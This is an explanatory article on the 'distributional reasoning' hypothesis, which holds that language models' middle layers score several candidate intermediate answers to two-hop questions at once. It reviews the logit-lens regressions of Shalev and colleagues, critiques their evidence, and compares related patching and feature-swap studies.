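# Distributional reasoning: how language models represent several candidate intermediate answers to two-hop questions

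## Two-hop questions and how a model's middle layers are read

Distributional reasoning is a hypothesis about how a large language model answers a two-step question without writing down either step. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, reported that the middle layers of several models give scores to many possible results of the first step at once. A simple linear map from those scores predicts fairly well how the model scores the possible final answers, even when the question is about an invented person. Shalev et al. take this to imply parallel paths of reasoning, but it could also be a correlation that only looks like reasoning. Their experiments did not test cause and effect directly.

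Answering a two-hop question requires two facts in sequence. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) includes the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which requires first the fact that Stevie Wonder sings the song and then the name of his mother. Wonder is the intermediate answer ("bridge entity" in many papers), and his mother is the final answer. The intermediate answer appears neither in the prompt nor in a correct reply, so finding out whether the model used it requires examining the model's internal activations.

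### From a prompt to a single token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word or a fragment. One version of Llama 3.1, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors one layer at a time. A hidden state is the vector for one token position after a given layer. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each hidden state has 1,600 numbers and the stack has 48 layers.

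In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then works on each position separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the new hidden state as the sum of the old one, the output of attention and the output of the feed-forward block. A hidden state is therefore a running total that each layer adds to.

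After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a raw score called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the model uses these probabilities to choose the next token. Each run produces one token, so the model appends that token to the text and runs again to produce another.

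Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country where some person was born, and the first token of its reply is the capital. The model produced the answer in one run, and the user can't tell from the reply whether the country played a part. When a model writes out a chain of thought, it first prints the country, which a reader can check and which becomes part of the input to the next run. With a one-token answer, any intermediate step exists only as part of a hidden state.

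### Four ways from a banana to the letter y

Shalev and colleagues use a running example that asks which letter the name of a banana's colour begins with. The first step gives "yellow" and the second gives "y". The researchers distinguish four strategies a model could use to reach the answer in one run.

A language model could find the first letter of a banana's colour in several ways. The simplest is a chain, in which the model extracts the colour of a banana, yellow, and then extracts the first letter of "yellow". It could also use a direct lookup, retrieving "first letter of the colour's name" as a single attribute of bananas without first finding the colour. It could rely on loose association alone, if the words "banana", "color" and "letter" are each statistically tied to "y" and together raise its score. Under distributional reasoning, the first step raises the scores of several colours,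 yellow most but also brown and green. The second step acts on all of them at once, so the scores of "y", "b" and "g" all rise.

A model that follows a chain could also hold evidence for both yellow and green, so uncertainty alone does not distinguish a chain from distributional reasoning. But a chain would require the model to select one colour before it looked up a letter, whereas in distributional reasoning it never selects one, and brown keeps contributing to b up to the output.

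Training rewards correct next-token predictions without specifying which of these routes a model should use to reach them. Shalev and colleagues expect models to mix strategies, with the mix depending on the wording of the prompt, the type of question and the subject. Evidence that a model uses one strategy on one set of questions is therefore not evidence against its using the others on different questions.

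### The logit lens

Finding out whether a model represents colours before it answers with a letter requires a way to read its hidden states. In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) proposed a method called the logit lens, which takes very little compute. A model normally applies its output matrix only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer, which gives every token a logit at that layer. On GPT-2, the earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and still later ones gave good guesses. After the text "an aut", for instance, the lens showed "oreceptor" before the model converged on the correct "oregressive".

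The lens is not guaranteed to work. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same outputs, but the lens would then produce gibberish. One likely reason this doesn't happen in GPT-2 is that each layer only adds to the running total, so the vector's coordinates tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next.

Shalev and colleagues write the lens as

$$activation_l(word) = (W x^l)_t$$

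Here $x^l$ is the output of layer $l$ after normalisation (a rescaling step), $W$ is the output matrix, and $t$ is the vocabulary index of the one token that stands for the word. The product $W x^l$ is a list of logits for the whole vocabulary, and the subscript selects the logit for that token. The paper uses "activation" and "logit" to mean the same thing. It reports that for the banana question, the colour names had high logits in the middle layers of Llama-2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, and the letters overtook them at around layer 30.

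*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on the models BLOOM and GPT Neo, and warned that even where it seems to work, the same feature may take different forms in different layers. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. But it learns the correction by matching the model's final output, and Barez and colleagues report that it skips more of the intermediate computation than the logit lens does, which makes it a poor tool for finding intermediate answers. Another alternative is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It scores a token by how strongly a hidden state would push the model, on average over many texts, towards producing that token now or later. It gives readable results in some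 earlier layers where the logit lens does not, and Anthropic, where the work was done, reports that the intermediate steps of a maths problem appear in it in the right order.

Even a clear logit lens result shows only that information is present. A high logit for yellow at layer 25 does not mean that any later layer uses it. Lincroft and colleagues caution that the lens can also miss information that later layers use, because that information may never reach the top of the ranking. To learn what a model uses, researchers have to change a hidden state and see how the output changes.

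Within those limits, the lens provides some evidence about the four strategies. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) applied it to a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using questions where the model got both steps and the whole question right. When the model had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, the antonym appeared in the lens's output before the Spanish word. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, it answered correctly even though no director appeared. In 82 percent of examples, the trace of the intermediate answer was either very weak or strong, so models do seem to use more than one route. However, the measure records how high the correct intermediate answer ranks and ignores other candidates, so it cannot distinguish a chain from distributional reasoning. Where no trace appears, it also cannot distinguish a direct lookup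 from loose association.

### From one vector of scores to another

Shalev and colleagues look at the other candidates too. They read off the logits of a whole category of words. A1 is the vector of logits for all candidate intermediate answers, such as every colour, at a middle layer. A2 is the vector of logits for all candidate final answers, such as every letter, at the last layer. Their hypothesis has two parts:

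$$A1 = f_{Q1}(subject)$$

$$A2 = Q2 \times A1$$

The function $f_{Q1}$ represents how the lower layers get from a banana to a set of colour scores, and it can be arbitrarily complicated. The bolder part of the hypothesis is that a single matrix, Q2, approximates the effect of the upper layers on these two sets of words, even though those layers are far from linear. If there are $c_1$ colours and $c_2$ letters, Q2 has $c_2$ rows and $c_1$ columns.

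Q2 depends on the second step and not on the subject. The same matrix for "first letter of" must work for a banana, a tomato and a fire engine, so all the differences between them must enter through A1. Without this restriction, the equation could be made to hold for any scores, because for any two vectors of scores (the first not all zeros), some matrix turns the first into the second. The restriction also makes the hypothesis testable, because a matrix fitted on some subjects should work on subjects that were not used in the fitting.

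As an example with invented numbers, suppose the lens gives yellow a score of 8, brown 5, green 4 and black 1 at some middle layer. Suppose also that the matrix for "first letter of" maps yellow to y, brown and black to b, and green to g.

| Letter | yellow (8) | brown (5) | green (4) | black (1) | Score of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
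| g | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The letter y correctly scores highest, but b comes second, with contributions from two colours, one of which hardly anyone would name. A matrix fitted to a real model will be messier, because its entries can be fractions or negative numbers and every intermediate answer can contribute a little to each final answer.

The "distribution" here, A1, is a vector of raw scores rather than probabilities that add up to one. Softmax over the four invented colour scores gives yellow about 94 percent and brown and black together just under 5 percent, while softmax over the three letter scores gives b about 12 percent, so adding logits is not the same as adding the probabilities of each route to b. Adding 10 to every colour's score leaves the colours' probabilities unchanged, but the same matrix then gives b a score of 26 and y a score of 18. The hypothesis concerns how scores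 move together, and it does not imply that the model holds calibrated probabilities for the colour of a banana.

Shalev and colleagues liken the process to spreading activation, a model of human memory by the psychologists Collins and Loftus. As *Spreading activation in nonverbal memory networks* summarises the model, activating one concept also activates others along links of varying strength, so raspberry activates blackberry strongly and orange weakly.

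### The questions and the models

The main experiments use questions about celebrities from Compositional Celebrities, a dataset that Ofir Press and colleagues built to test whether models can combine two facts. Shalev and colleagues use 6,547 prompts of 14 types, or about 470 per type. In every prompt, the first step is to identify the country where a celebrity was born, which is the intermediate answer. The types differ in the second step: the country's capital, calling code, internet domain, latitude, longitude or numeric ISO code; the name, abbreviation or symbol of its currency; or its own name in Russian, Japanese, Urdu, Spanish or Estonian. A1 has 117 entries for every type, one for each country that is an intermediate answer in the dataset. A2 covers all the final answers for a given type, and each type has its own Q2 matrix.

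The lens scores tokens, so each answer needs one representative token. This is generally the first token the model could use to begin that answer, such as "US" for the United States. For calling codes, this leaves only the first digit, from 1 to 9, so the matrix has nine rows and 117 columns. Using one token per answer makes some tasks coarser than they sound, because a model can score the right first digit highly without having the right code. It also rules out categories without clear representative tokens; the authors give years as an example.

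A model might begin its reply with "The" or the celebrity's name, and the logits at that point would then reveal little about capitals. The paper therefore adds a suffix to each question that makes the answer the natural next token, such as "The capital is" or "The calling code is +". The suffixes for latitude and longitude have a small flaw, because they end with a minus sign for some countries and not others, so the prompt reveals the hemisphere.

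The experiments cover four models: Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 with 13 billion, Llama-3 with 8 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. Their weights are public, so their hidden states can be inspected. The experiments use an 8-bit version of Mistral, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory.

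## Regressions and rankings on real and invented people

Shalev and colleagues tested their hypothesis by looking for the Q2 matrix. For each of the 14 question types and each layer, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the last-layer logits of all possible final answers (A2) from the 117 country logits at that layer (A1).

To test each matrix on people who had played no part in fitting it, they used five-fold cross-validation. They split the roughly 470 prompts of a type into five parts, fitted the regression on four of them, predicted the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. Their measure of success was

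$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the language model's logit for one final answer, such as Paris, on prompt $i$. The regression's prediction of that logit is $\hat{y}_i$, and $\bar{y}$ is the average logit for Paris over all the prompts. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are only as good as always guessing the average, and negative if they are worse. The paper computes R² separately for each final answer and takes the unweighted mean, so a capital that is rarely the right answer counts as much as a common one like Washington.

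### Country scores predict final scores

Averaging the paper's results over the 14 question types, at two-thirds of each model's depth, gives the following.

| Model | Average R² | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.58 | 0.22 (Russian names) | 0.86 (calling codes) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.54 | 0.32 (Russian names) | 0.76 (calling codes) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 0.42 (Spanish names) | 0.84 (calling codes) |
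| Llama-3-8B | 0.53 | 0.26 (Russian names) | 0.78 (currency symbols) |

The calling-code result is less impressive than it looks, because the regression predicts only the first digit. That digit mostly gives the part of the world (2 for Africa, 5 for Latin America), so a rough idea of where someone comes from is enough to predict it. The worst results come from the five question types about a country's name in another language, which average 0.35 in Llama-2-13B, against 0.70 for the other nine. This is odd, since getting from Germany to its Spanish name seems no harder than getting to its currency. The reason may be that each answer is limited to one token, and the first token of a Russian or Urdu word can be a single letter that many countries' names share.

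Cross-validation rules out the possibility that a matrix with 117 columns memorised the prompts, but it does not show that more than one country matters on any given prompt. Even if a model selected one country and looked up its capital, France and Paris would both score high for the French celebrities and low for the rest. Over a few hundred celebrities, the regression would then find that France predicts Paris. The R² of 0.59 for capitals in Llama-2-13B could come largely from this effect. One way to test this would be to leave out the French celebrities and check whether a higher score for France still goes with a higher score for Paris among the rest, but the paper reports no such test.

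Shalev and colleagues also ran the regressions with different predictors, the final answers' own logits at the same layer. On average, the country logits in the middle layers predicted the last-layer scores better than the final answers' middle-layer logits did. The authors take this as further support for the role of the intermediate answers. But the comparison is uneven because, for calling codes, it uses 117 country logits and only nine digit logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, so 117 logits preserve far more of that state than nine do, whatever words they belong to.

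The obvious control is to repeat the regression with 117 arbitrary tokens in place of the countries. If these did nearly as well, the high R² would show only that the middle layers already hold information about the answer in some form. The paper reports no such control, so it remains open whether the predictors have to be countries. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe (a small model that reads hidden states) on arbitrary labels and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) checked its own high R² values against shuffled and random targets. Shuffling would add little here, because cross-validation already catches a regression that fits noise.

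### Matching ranks

R² concerns how scores vary from person to person. Shalev and colleagues also looked at the average scores at each layer. After the middle layers, the logits of several countries rise together, and the most relevant country sometimes becomes the most probable next token, even though a country makes no sense after "The capital is". In later layers, the countries' logits fall and those of the final answers rise until the output.

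That order may depend on the method used to read the layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) used Patchscopes, which decodes a hidden state by inserting it into another prompt. On two-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token in a slightly earlier layer, on average, than the intermediate answer.

To compare the two sets of scores, Shalev and colleagues sorted the countries' middle-layer logits from highest to lowest to form a vector, S1. They put the last-layer logits of the matching final answers in the same order to form a second vector, S2. If S1 begins with the scores of France, Belgium and Canada, S2 begins with those of Paris, Brussels and Ottawa. They then averaged each vector over the prompts, kept the top ten positions, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two, which compares orderings and ignores the size of the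 gaps. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

At two-thirds depth, 33 of the 56 combinations of model and question type reach 0.9 or more, and seven are negative. The rank correlations often disagree with the regressions:

| Question type | Model | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama-2-13B | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Capitals | Llama-3-8B | 0.59 | −0.10 |
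| ISO codes | Llama-2-7B | 0.64 | −0.96 |
| Russian names | Llama-2-13B | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Russian names | Llama-3-8B | 0.26 | −0.68 |

R² and the rank correlation can disagree because R² measures variation around each answer's average, while the rank correlation compares the averages. Distributional reasoning should still produce high values of both, and the almost perfectly reversed order for ISO codes is hard to reconcile with it. The codes may be partly responsible, since they roughly follow the alphabetical order of country names and their digits, unlike those of calling codes, don't indicate the region. Mistral nevertheless reached 0.95 on them.

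The high correlations have a weakness too, because an average over many prompts may not describe any one of them. Suppose again that a model follows a chain, and that on each prompt it raises the score of one capital by 10 points and leaves the others unchanged. It uses the country ranked first in the lens on six prompts out of ten, the country ranked second on three, and the country ranked third on one. The average increases at the first three positions are then 6, 3 and 1. These averages fall in the order that distributional reasoning predicts, even though only one capital's score rose on each prompt. A similar pattern over ten positions could also produce a correlation of 1.

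### The common-cause objection

Shalev and colleagues raise a more basic objection themselves. Yellow and y may both score high for a banana simply because both are attributes of bananas, with neither score depending on the other. Similarly, a French singer's name could evoke both France and Paris. Shalev and colleagues reply that independence is harder to argue if yellow, brown and green score high in that order and y, b and g follow in the same order.

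The reply is somewhat convincing for letters, since few texts connect bananas with the letter g. The letter b is a weaker example because "banana" begins with it. The reply is less convincing for countries. A singer whose name appears often near France and sometimes near Belgium will probably also appear often near Paris and sometimes near Brussels, so association alone also predicts a matching order. For latitude and longitude, the minus sign in some prompts could cause the country scores and the answer scores to shift together.

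Linear maps of this kind can also arise between two sets of logits when one cannot have produced the other. In *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, Peng, An and colleagues (2025) put the same word into two prompts, such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of". Most of the inputs were words like "Lit", which have no city or country to recall. They collected 10,000 pairs of logit vectors, fitted a linear map from city logits to country logits on half of them, and tested it on the rest. The predicted and actual country logits had a correlation of 0.89. The model ran the two prompts separately, so the city logits could not have caused the country logits.

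Peng and colleagues trace much of the effect to the vectors that represent words. They replaced most of the model's machinery with a single feed-forward network and trained it on pairs of sentences about cities and countries. It still generalized from a new fact about someone's city to their country with 98 percent success. Success fell to 23 percent when they changed which country went with which city. If the vectors for France and Paris are related in a similar way in the models that Shalev and colleagues studied, a hidden state that raises one word's score will tend to raise the other's without any second step.

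Their results slightly ease the worry about arbitrary predictors. Maps between unrelated attributes, such as city and gender, were weak, so a long list of logits does not predict just anything. But a good fit did not guarantee a sensible matrix. The map from "X+1=" to "X+2=" had a correlation of 0.93, but the largest weight did not fall on the right answer for any number. In the map from cities to countries, the largest weight for Indianapolis fell on India. Shalev and colleagues report how well their Q2 matrices predict, but not whether the largest weights connect France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, which would be easy and informative to check.

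Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, asked Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, for the capital of the state or country that contains a given city. The state or country was readable at the last position of the prompt, where Shalev and colleagues read A1, but editing it showed that the model did not use it there. The model used it at the position of the city's name instead. In such a case, A1 at the last position could predict A2 well without helping to produce it.

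### People who do not exist

The regressions might partly reflect direct links that a model may have stored between celebrities and capitals. To avoid such links, Shalev and colleagues had Google's Gemini model generate 100 fictitious names, then asked all 14 questions about each. They fitted the regressions on the real celebrities, this time using ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and applied them to the invented people without refitting.

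The average R² over the 14 types was about 0.38 for Llama-2-13B, 0.33 for Llama-2-7B, 0.45 for Mistral and 0.31 for Llama-3-8B. R² for calling codes stayed fairly high, at 0.61 in Llama-2-13B. For Urdu names it fell to 0.07 in Llama-2-7B and 0.06 in Llama-3-8B. Predictions for Russian names were already poor for real people, and R² was no lower for invented people in any of the four models.

This is the best evidence in the paper, because no model can have memorised the birthplace of Willow Moore, who is invented. A matrix fitted on other people still partly predicts the scores. But the model learned the link from a country to its capital from its training data, whoever the question is about, so the result does not support Shalev and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning process is independent of that data.

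So does the link from a name to a country. The list includes Luna Patel and Evelyn Garcia, and 20 of the 100 people have one of five Spanish surnames. Language models are good at using such cues. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared their guesses with the self-reported race of voters in Florida and North Carolina. The best accuracy was 84.7 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for an established method that combines surnames with places of residence. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes language models' advantage in guessing nationality to world knowledge from pre-training.

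Ambiguous names could even produce the spread of countries that distributional reasoning needs. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) gives the surname Lee as an example, since it is widespread in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries. Chloe Lee is on the list of invented people. (Not everyone on it is safely fictitious. Dylan Baker is also the name of an American actor, and Ryan Lewis that of an American music producer.)

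The R² values for the invented people are hard to interpret because of the names on the list. Nearly all the names without a Spanish surname look English, so the difference between English and Spanish surnames may account for much of the variation in the scores. A matrix that captured this difference and little else could have a respectable R². The list also biases R² downward, because scores for these names probably vary less than scores for celebrities from 117 countries, and errors of a given size lower R² more when there is less variation to explain. Part of the drop in R² from real to invented people may therefore be an artefact. Names drawn evenly from many countries would help with both problems.

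The experiment supports the narrower claim that the relation between country scores and final scores holds even when the model has learned no facts about the person. This is evidence against explanations that rely on remembered facts about individuals. It doesn't rule out a common cause, because the name "Garcia" can evoke both Mexico and the peso, just as a celebrity's name can.

### Favourite fruit and vegetables

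Another experiment used real people but asked about obscure attributes. Shalev and colleagues asked the models for the colour of each of 1,000 celebrities' favourite fruit, the first letter of that fruit, and the first letter of the celebrity's favourite vegetable. They assumed that the training data contain little about such preferences, so the models would have to make up an answer.

Across the four models, R² ranged from 0.27, for the first letter of the fruit in Llama-2-13B, to 0.56, for the first letter of the vegetable in Llama-3-8B. The authors fitted new regressions on the new questions, so the result shows that some matrix connects the scores of fruits with those of colours or letters. It does not show whether a matrix fitted on one group of subjects carries over to another. Applying the fruit matrices to invented people would have combined the strengths of the two experiments.

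The fruit and vegetable questions weaken the simplest version of the common-cause objection, because there is no obvious reason for a celebrity's name to evoke the letter c except through carrots or cucumbers. However, a name that begins with c might make both "carrot" and "c" more likely. In the colour question, "orange" is both a fruit and a colour, so if it appears in both lists, part of the fit may come from the word predicting itself.

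### The authors' limits and later work

Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical analyses do not show direct causality. They also note that all their questions have a similar structure, and that a different structure could change the results. Another limitation they list is that they excluded categories such as years.

That exclusion matters because countries seem to be an easy case. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) measured how often models that knew both facts could combine them without writing out the intermediate answer. The best models succeeded 80 percent of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5 percent when it was a year. Results from 14 questions about birthplaces may therefore be weak evidence about two-hop questions in general.

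As of December 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the regressions on newer models in published work. Peng and colleagues come closest, using Llama-3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, but their work relates separate prompts rather than layers within one run. A reading in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* resembles A1. When researchers asked a Claude model to silently count the characters in each line of a text, the Jacobian lens showed "forty" at the end of a 40-character line, along with 39, 41, 43, thirty and fifty. A newer model can evidently hold several candidates at once, but this task did not require a second step that used them.

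## Interventions on the intermediate answer

In an appendix, Shalev and colleagues describe one intervention, an experiment that changes a model's hidden states during a run, on the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B. For each prompt, they first recorded the probability of the model's most likely next token. They then ran the prompt again once per layer, each time replacing the hidden states at every position except the last with zeros at that layer, and recorded the same token's new probability. Their score for layer $l$ is

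$$intervention\_score^l = 1 - \frac{prob}{baseline}$$

The score is 0 if the zeros make no difference and 1 if they reduce the token's probability to 0. The average score fell sharply after layer 15 and was minimal from layer 25 onward.

Feeding zeros into a network is a drastic intervention, which makes the small effect from layer 25 more convincing. By then the last position holds nearly everything the model needs for its answer, so the late change from countries to capitals must happen there. But the experiment leaves the last position intact, including any countries and capitals already represented there. The result would be the same whether the model already represented Paris by layer 25 or still had to derive it from France. To test whether candidate countries produce candidate capitals, researchers have to change the countries.

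### Raising one intermediate answer

Yang and colleagues had tried something similar a few months earlier, though only for the correct intermediate answer. They used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types and Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To test the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of a description such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'") and measured the same token's log probability again. It was higher for the description that referred to Wonder in about 70 percent of cases, and this share was higher in larger models.

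For the second hop, they asked whether a stronger trace of Wonder brings the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names Wonder. They moved the hidden state a tiny step in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

$$\hat{x}^l(\alpha) = x^l + \alpha \nabla_{x^l} \mathrm{EntRec}(x^l)$$

Here $\mathrm{EntRec}$ is the log probability from the first test and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. In about 60 percent of cases, the step brought the output for "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" closer to the output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance would give 50 percent. This share did not grow with model size.

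Both tests succeeded together in about 40 percent of cases, against 25 percent by chance. That figure adds little to the other two, because independent events with frequencies of 70 and 60 percent would coincide 42 percent of the time. The second test also records only the direction of the effect, so a negligible improvement counts as much as a large one. And because one token's probability can rise only if others fall, the step that raises the probability of Wonder also lowers the probabilities of rival singers, so it cannot show what a rival contributes.

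The average rates conceal wide variation between types of question. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the joint rate exceeded 64 percent for up to 12 of the 52 types. Some of the most reliable types had a country as the intermediate answer, such as questions asking for the president of the country with a given anthem. Shalev and colleagues' questions about birthplaces may therefore be among those where a model is most likely to use the intermediate answer.

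### The order in which the answers appear

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied where and when each answer becomes readable. In one of their questions, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the intermediate answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model still answered correctly without the song or the word "performer".

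Their main tool was Patchscopes, with a second prompt that gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder, "x". A hidden state from the question replaces the hidden state for "x", and the model continues the text. If it writes about John Lennon, the hidden state encoded him in some form. They patched the hidden state from each layer of the question into every layer of the second prompt and generated three continuations each time. They counted a question layer as encoding Lennon if any of its continuations named him, which is a generous criterion.

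At the end of the first hop (the word "Imagine"), Patchscopes found the intermediate answer in 41 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model and whether the model answered the question correctly. The table gives the average layer at which each answer first became readable, for questions the models answered correctly.

| Model (number of layers) | Intermediate answer, end of first hop | Intermediate answer, last position | Final answer, last position |
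|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (32) | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama-2-13B (40) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3-70B (80) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia-12B (36) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the intermediate answer appears at the end of the first hop well before the final answer appears at the last position. Biran and colleagues conclude that models work through the two hops in sequence. But at the last position, the final answer appears before the intermediate answer in three of the six models. This fits poorly with the two-phase picture of Shalev and colleagues, in which countries rise at the last position and capitals then replace them. Shalev and colleagues used two of these three models, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-2-13B, the final answer becomes readable around layer 17, but they take the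 country scores in their examples from layer 25. Those countries could be left over from a step that the model had already completed.

The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different sets of questions. In Llama-2-13B, Patchscopes detected the intermediate answer at the last position in 34 percent of the correctly answered cases and the final answer in 71 percent. Patchscopes may also make the final answer look earlier than it is, because the inserted state passes through further layers when the model runs the second prompt, and those layers might complete the second hop.

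Another experiment by Biran and colleagues shows that extra layers can help a model answer two-hop questions. In this method, called back-patching, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position in the same prompt, so that it passed through the layers in between a second time. They tried this on questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts. For 32 to 66 percent of these questions, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. Their explanation is that the model sometimes finds the intermediate answer, such as John Lennon, too late, after the layers that store his wife's name.

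The 66 percent is an upper bound, because a 40-layer model has 780 pairs of layers and a question counts as a success if any one of them works. Back-patching also doesn't help to distinguish a chain from distributional reasoning, because a second pass through the layers that store facts should help a model that carries several candidates as much as a model that carries one.

### Recall in no fixed order

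*Layer-Order Inversion* extended the Patchscopes analysis to questions with up to four hops, in Llama-3-8B and the older 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The paper defines an inversion as a case where the final answer becomes readable at the last position at an earlier layer than an intermediate answer does at the question's subject (the song, in the Lennon example). Two-hop questions showed no inversions. In Llama 3, the intermediate answer became readable at the subject around layer 5, and the final answer at the last position around layer 10.

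On four-hop questions, by contrast, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 at layer 4.2 on average, before even the first intermediate answer, at layer 5.6. In GPT-J, the final answer still became readable after the first intermediate answer (layer 9.5 against 5.4), but GPT-J answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly, compared with 275 for Llama 3.

An answer that is readable by layer 4 looks more like a guess from the wording than the result of four steps. The researchers call it an "intuition-like" signal. To test whether it matters, they added noise to the subject of a question, which disrupted the run, and then copied single activations from the noisy run into a normal one. In GPT-J, copying early-layer activations at the last few positions lowered the probability of the right answer more than copying those at the subject did, especially for questions with more hops. In Llama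 3, copying at the last few positions had much less effect than copying at the subject, so the stronger model apparently relied less on early guesses.

The paper's explanation is a "probabilistic recall-and-extract" process. Early feed-forward layers recall many related facts, each with some probability, at several positions in the text. Recall can proceed from layer to layer at one position, or be triggered directly by the context accumulated at a later position. Attention in deeper layers then extracts what is relevant to the answer. The paper describes the whole process as a superposition of probabilistic reasoning paths.

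This resembles distributional reasoning in that the model holds several possibilities without first settling on one. But the experiments track successive links of one correct chain, such as Lennon and Ono, whereas distributional reasoning concerns rivals for the same link, such as France and Belgium. The two accounts also differ on where the final scores come from. For Shalev and colleagues, the scores of capitals result from those of countries through the Q2 matrix. In recall-and-extract, the context can evoke a capital before any country becomes readable, which is close to the common-cause objection.

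### Swapping the intermediate answer

Replacing one intermediate answer with another is a better test of cause and effect than comparing the layers at which they appear. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried this on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completes with "Austin".

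They first built a replacement model, which approximates the original using about 30 million features. A feature is a learned pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then used this model to draw an attribution graph, a map of which features raise or lower the activity of others on a given prompt. In the graph, one path ran from Dallas to Texas, which combined with "capital" to lead to Austin, and another ran from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

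The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". An association between Dallas and Austin cannot explain that answer, so the later layers must have used the injected California features to find a capital.

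The swap does not show how much of Austin's original score came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Some swaps needed stronger injections, particularly those that replaced Texas with a place that isn't a US state. Lindsey and colleagues present the example as proof that the mechanism exists, and estimate that their attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

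Similar swaps work in models that process images, though they don't always produce the right new answer. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) showed a model the Canadian flag and changed the country-related part of the model's hidden state, which changed the answer from Ottawa to Athens. In a question about an airport code, replacing Denmark with Jamaica changed the answer from Copenhagen's code to Singapore's instead of Kingston's. Removing the old answer is evidently easier than producing the right new one.

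Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reports a larger test, with 213 questions and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It was already known that a model fine-tuned (trained further) on an invented fact, such as that someone is now a citizen of Japan, can repeat the fact but often cannot name the head of state of that person's country. Shi suspected that, for the second hop, the model was still getting the old country from the phrase that describes it, "the country of citizenship of" the person.

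To test this, Shi took the original model's hidden state for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan" and inserted it at the end of the descriptive phrase in the fine-tuned model. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from between 0.21 and 0.28, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 0.55. The gains in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B were smaller. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 0.20. In unedited models, inserting an entity this way gave accuracies of 0.57 to 0.68, compared with 0.43 to 0.51 when the models combined facts of their own.

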